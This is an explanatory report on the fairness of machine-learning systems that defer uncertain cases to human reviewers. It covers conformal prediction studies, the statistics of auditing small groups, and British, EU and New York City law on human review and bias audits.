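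Many of the estimates for individual groups were not statistically significant, so the researchers rely on consistency across tasks. The participants were also not experts, and a wrong answer had no serious consequences.

In a follow-up study, *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people and added a fourth task, predicting income, in which the groups were racial. Methods that gave groups lists of more similar length tended to help them more evenly, while methods whose lists included the true answer at more similar rates across groups helped less evenly. A good compromise was to ignore the pictured person's group and calibrate separately for each cluster of similar answers, such as occupations that are about equally hard to recognise.

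The language models are a rough substitute for people. In all three original tasks, results from the models and from human participants matched on which conformal list helped groups less evenly, but this would happen by chance one time in eight. Some effects were also larger with the models. In the voice task, lists that included the true answer 90% of the time for each group helped one gender 28% more than the other when people used them, and 79% more when a language model did.

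### Equal true-answer coverage and unequal deferral

Prediction sets can also trigger deferral. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025), a preprint, studies a system that sends a yes-or-no case to a reviewer whenever the set contains both answers. Using a separate cut-off for each demographic group widened the gap in deferral rates between groups on all six datasets tested. On a dataset of German borrowers, the system deferred 39.1% of one group's cases and 14.4% of the other's.

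The benefit was less consistent. The gap in true-answer coverage shrank on two datasets, stayed the same on one and grew on three. The preprint reports that the average deferral gap rose from 5.2 to 12.5 percentage points, but a simple average of its six results gives a rise from about 4 to 11.

The preprint also argues that equal true-answer coverage and equal deferral are incompatible when the outcome is more common in one group, but this is not true without further conditions. Suppose a lender's calibrated model gives half of group A a 10% risk of default and the other half 50%, while it gives half of group B a 90% risk and the other half 50%. Then 30% of A and 70% of B will default. If the lists include every answer with a probability of at least 20%, the model defers the applicants with a 50% risk, who make up half of each group, and true-answer coverage is 95% in both. The conflict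 arises when one group is harder to predict, which often but not always accompanies a difference in default rates.

The preprint's reviewers were simulated, and in the main results they were equally accurate with both groups. In an additional test, they judged 85% of one group's cases correctly and 95% of the other's. In that test, deferring more cases from the group with 85% reviewer accuracy made the gap in final accuracy up to 2.2 times as large.

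### Measuring small groups

To choose between these rules, the hypothetical lender has to know whether its reviewers make fewer errors than the model on the B cases passed to them. Suppose it audits 1,000 decisions, of which about 100 concern members of B, and reviewers made 30 of those. If the reviewers got six wrong, their estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 37%. Whether equal coverage helps B depends on whether the true rate is above or below 26.7%, which is well inside that interval, so the audit can't settle the question.

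The lender would need about 630 such cases to have an 80% chance of telling a 20% error rate from a 26.7% one, assuming the model and the reviewers make mistakes independently. It would have to audit about 21,000 people to find that many. It would also have to know the right answer in each case, which it cannot learn for applicants it refused.

Calibrating prediction sets for a small group has the same problem. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* recommends at least 50 calibration cases per group. Even with 50, the share of a group's prediction sets that contain the true answer would typically miss the 90% target by about four points.

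The worst-off group is also hard to identify, because among many small groups some will do badly by chance. Tomar studied this with US census data, dividing people by race and sex and leaving out groups with fewer than 25 test records. (Some laws also let auditors omit very small groups.) Two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the data sample, had different worst-off groups 58.4% of the time. An auditor who reports only one run may therefore direct help to the wrong group.

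The group labels are often missing as well. An organisation may never have collected them, or people may have declined to give them. Tomar hid some or all of the labels during training and found that this changed which fairness method an audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different seed changed the recommendation even more often, in 53.8%. But Tomar still used every label to measure the gaps between groups, which a real auditor with missing labels could not do, so the result does not show that missing labels are harmless.

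An auditor can guess people's groups from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did for credit records, but wrong guesses make the differences between groups look smaller. Suppose 30% of the people the lender's auditor labels as B belong to A and are typical of that group. The auditor would find that the model passes on 22.5% of B's cases, when the real figure is 30%.

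## What the law requires of the fallback

Operators can choose whether to follow researchers' fairness rules, but they must obey the law. Discrimination law can apply even to a fallback trigger that doesn't use race or sex, and data protection law sometimes gives people a right to human review. In this section, "groups" means demographic groups.

Sargeant and colleagues study British law using two hypothetical machine-learning systems, one that helps loan officers and one that predicts reoffending to help judges. They use these case studies to test legal arguments and do not measure outcomes for real people.

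### The Equality Act test

The credit example is the lender described earlier that withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. It measures uncertainty by entropy. With a threshold of 0.8 bits, for instance, it would withhold the prediction for every applicant whose estimated risk of default is between about 24% and 76%.

The Equality Act 2010 bans *direct discrimination*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, disability or age. With few exceptions, a good reason is no defence. Sargeant and colleagues think using an entropy threshold probably does not count as direct discrimination. British courts have generally looked for a very close match between the criterion and the characteristic, like the one between pregnancy and sex, whereas entropy also depends on other things, such as data quality.

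*Indirect discrimination* is the more plausible claim. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify the rule. The claimant must first identify the rule, which is easy here because the lender applies the same threshold to every application.

The claimant then has to show the disadvantage. If the invented lender's groups A and B are two ethnic groups, members of B are six times as likely as members of A to face a longer wait and one officer's unaided judgment. Sargeant and colleagues argue that being diverted into a less consistent process is itself enough of a disadvantage. The claim is stronger if the uncertainty comes from poor calibration that the lender could have corrected.

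Finally, the lender can try to justify the threshold as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as making fewer mistakes. Whether it can do so depends on how often its reviewers err. If they err on 5% of the cases passed to them, the lender can show that the threshold reduces mistakes, but if they err on 40%, the threshold increases them. At 35%, mistakes fall slightly overall but rise in group B, so the lender would be defending a rule that helps one ethnic group and harms the other.

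Sargeant and colleagues doubt that officers can be relied on to improve decisions. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that most decision-makers did no better than chance when they overruled an algorithm. That research was on bail judges, although Sargeant and colleagues describe it as evidence about lenders.

The lender also has to consider less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibrating the model or setting a separate threshold for each group. But separate thresholds might create a new legal problem, because treating applicants differently based on a protected characteristic comes close to direct discrimination.

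The Act helps people with little data only if they share a protected characteristic. Race includes nationality, so newcomers to Britain might have a claim. Someone whose credit file is thin because they have always paid in cash probably would not.

### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues favour an alternative called *selective friction*, in which the officer always sees the prediction, but an uncertain one comes with a yellow flag. The trigger changes only how the prediction appears, so this is not abstention.

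They consider the flag legally safer because all applicants go through the same process and the officer keeps whatever useful information the prediction contains. A court is therefore more likely to find the flag proportionate, although it can still lead to bad decisions.

| Uncertain prediction | Officer's decision | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Refuse | The officer ignored the flag and accepted a biased prediction |
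| Low risk | Refuse | The officer took the flag as a bad sign, or was prejudiced |
| Low risk | Approve | The officer accepted the prediction uncritically, and the borrower later defaults |
| High risk | Approve | The officer overruled a correct warning |

Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the second row. If officers overruled favourable predictions more often for one ethnic group, the flag would harm the people it was meant to protect, and selective friction could itself be unlawful. The lender might then have to train its officers better or make them record their reasons for overruling the model.

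Sargeant and colleagues say selective friction has not been proven to lead to better decisions. In the earlier experiments with clinicians and wildlife photographs, people did worse when they saw a model's wrong predictions. Selective friction would still show people those predictions, so the legally safer design may be the less accurate one.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS reoffending scores in sentencing, as long as the score came with five written warnings and was not the only basis for the sentence. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges much more sceptical of the scores. The same warnings accompany every score, so a judge cannot use them to identify which scores are especially uncertain.

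British public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before they adopt a system. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check whether its facial-recognition software was biased. The breach did not depend on proof of bias. Sargeant and colleagues think a public body would probably breach the duty if it bought a prediction tool without asking about calibration within groups. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

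### Human review under British data law

Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, but the change is not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The old rule, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling*, gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions.

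The new rules are Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). They generally allow such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain "human intervention".

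If the invented lender automatically refuses everyone with less than a year of records, a refused applicant can probably demand that a person look at the case. But the four articles do not specify how skilled that person must be, what information they must consider or how quickly they must act. Ministers can add rules on how and when the review happens.

These rights apply only if the original decision involved no "meaningful human involvement". An applicant whom the model refuses by itself can therefore demand a human review, but one whose case goes to a loan officer cannot do so under these articles, unless the officer's role was too slight to count as meaningful. People with little data are more likely to have their cases sent to an officer, and may have had the worse decision.

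Sargeant and colleagues point out that this gives companies an incentive to add a reviewer just to avoid the safeguards. The reviewer may introduce biases that breach the Equality Act. They recommend that organisations log how uncertain each prediction was, whether the reviewer agreed with it, and why.

It is not yet clear how much involvement is "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. The ICO also spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Applicants to those employers may have a right to a review that nobody has told them about.

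### Human review and oversight in the EU

The EU has kept the stricter approach. Article 22 of its GDPR generally bars significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 12, the organisation has a month to tell the person what it has done about a request, and can extend this by two months if necessary.

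In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed one way around Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It is therefore not enough to have a loan officer who almost always follows the score to avoid Article 22.

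The ruling is less useful to someone with no score, because the lender has no score to draw on. But if the lender's own system automatically refuses all such applicants, each refusal is probably itself a solely automated decision.

The EU AI Act covers the reviewer in more detail. It treats credit scoring and hiring as high-risk uses. Developers must design systems for these uses so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting them too much and override them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements don't guarantee that reviewers make fewer mistakes than the model.

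These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Law | Does it grant a review? | Does it set the quality? | Does it limit delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010 (UK) | No | Indirectly: a review that does not reduce mistakes is hard to justify | Indirectly: longer waits can count as a disadvantage |
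| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, on request, after a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | No | No, but ministers can add rules |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, on request, if the decision relies on a contract or consent | No | Article 12 requires a reply within one to three months |
| EU AI Act | No, but people can ask for an explanation of some decisions | It sets standards for the reviewer's competence and authority, but not for accuracy | No |

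None of these laws requires a system to pass on a case because the data are thin.

### New York's rule for small categories

New York City regulates hiring tools through audits instead of individual reviews. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results but does not have to offer applicants another selection process.

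The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the details in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and in each combination of these. The main measure is

*impact ratio = a category's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected category*

US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful disparity. But a ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

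Under New York's default rule for scarce data, an auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. As Tomar notes, this exception comes from the department's rules, not from the law itself.

An example in the rules shows why the exception exists. Of 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selects seven of them, or 41.2%. It selects 52.2% of white men, the category with the highest rate, so the women's impact ratio is 0.789. This is the only ratio below 0.8, and selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90. Because they are only 0.7% of the applicants, an auditor could leave out their ratio, and every remaining ratio would be above 0.8.

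With so few people, the ratio can indicate a disparity that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Suppose a tool selects half of a large comparison group. If each member of a category of 17 also has a 50% chance of being selected, the category's ratio will still fall below 0.8 about 17% of the time. If each member has only a 30% chance, the ratio will be at least 0.8 about 22% of the time.

A tiny category can also distort the other categories' ratios. If a tool selects all three members of a category, its selection rate is 100%, and a category with a rate of 52% then has a ratio of 0.52. Auditors seem to disagree about which categories can serve as the comparison. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 published audits and found that 54% included a ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the official definition.

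These are good reasons to be careful with small categories, but a percentage is a poor way to define them, since reliability depends mainly on the number of people. Another example in the rules has 168 applicants, so a category of four is above 2% and the auditor must include it. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, said in a comment published on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it received 368,536 applications in one year. An auditor reviewing all of them could leave out a category of 7,000 people, even though the margin of error on its selection rate would be only about one percentage point. A minimum number of people, like the 25 test records that Tomar required, would make more sense.

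The exception repeatedly affects the same groups. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) compare it with the city's census figures. If applicants mirrored the population, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial men and women would each fall below 2%. These are six of the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity in the rules. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing company, want the city to drop the exception.

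The rules limit the harm from excluding a category by requiring the auditor to publish the number of applicants in it, their selection rate and the reason for leaving out their ratio. A reader can then calculate the ratio, but nobody has to point out a low one. The city also does not require employers to act on audit results, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

Missing labels may be a bigger obstacle to measuring these groups. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated how far a category's selection rate could move if all the unlabelled people belonged to it:

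*selected ÷ (category + unlabelled) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unlabelled) ÷ (category + unlabelled)*

The example with 2,571 applicants also has 250 people of unknown sex or race. The true rate for Native American and Alaska Native women could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 96%, compared with 32% to 70% for white men. All 250 are very unlikely to belong to one category, but even a few would matter in a category of 17 people. Auditors may not guess the missing race or sex.

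An auditor who has too few real records for a statistically significant audit can use "test data" instead. The department has set no standard for statistical significance or test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data, and that some of the data consisted of randomly generated scores, which contain no information about how the tool treats anyone.

The rules have been in force since July 2023. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).
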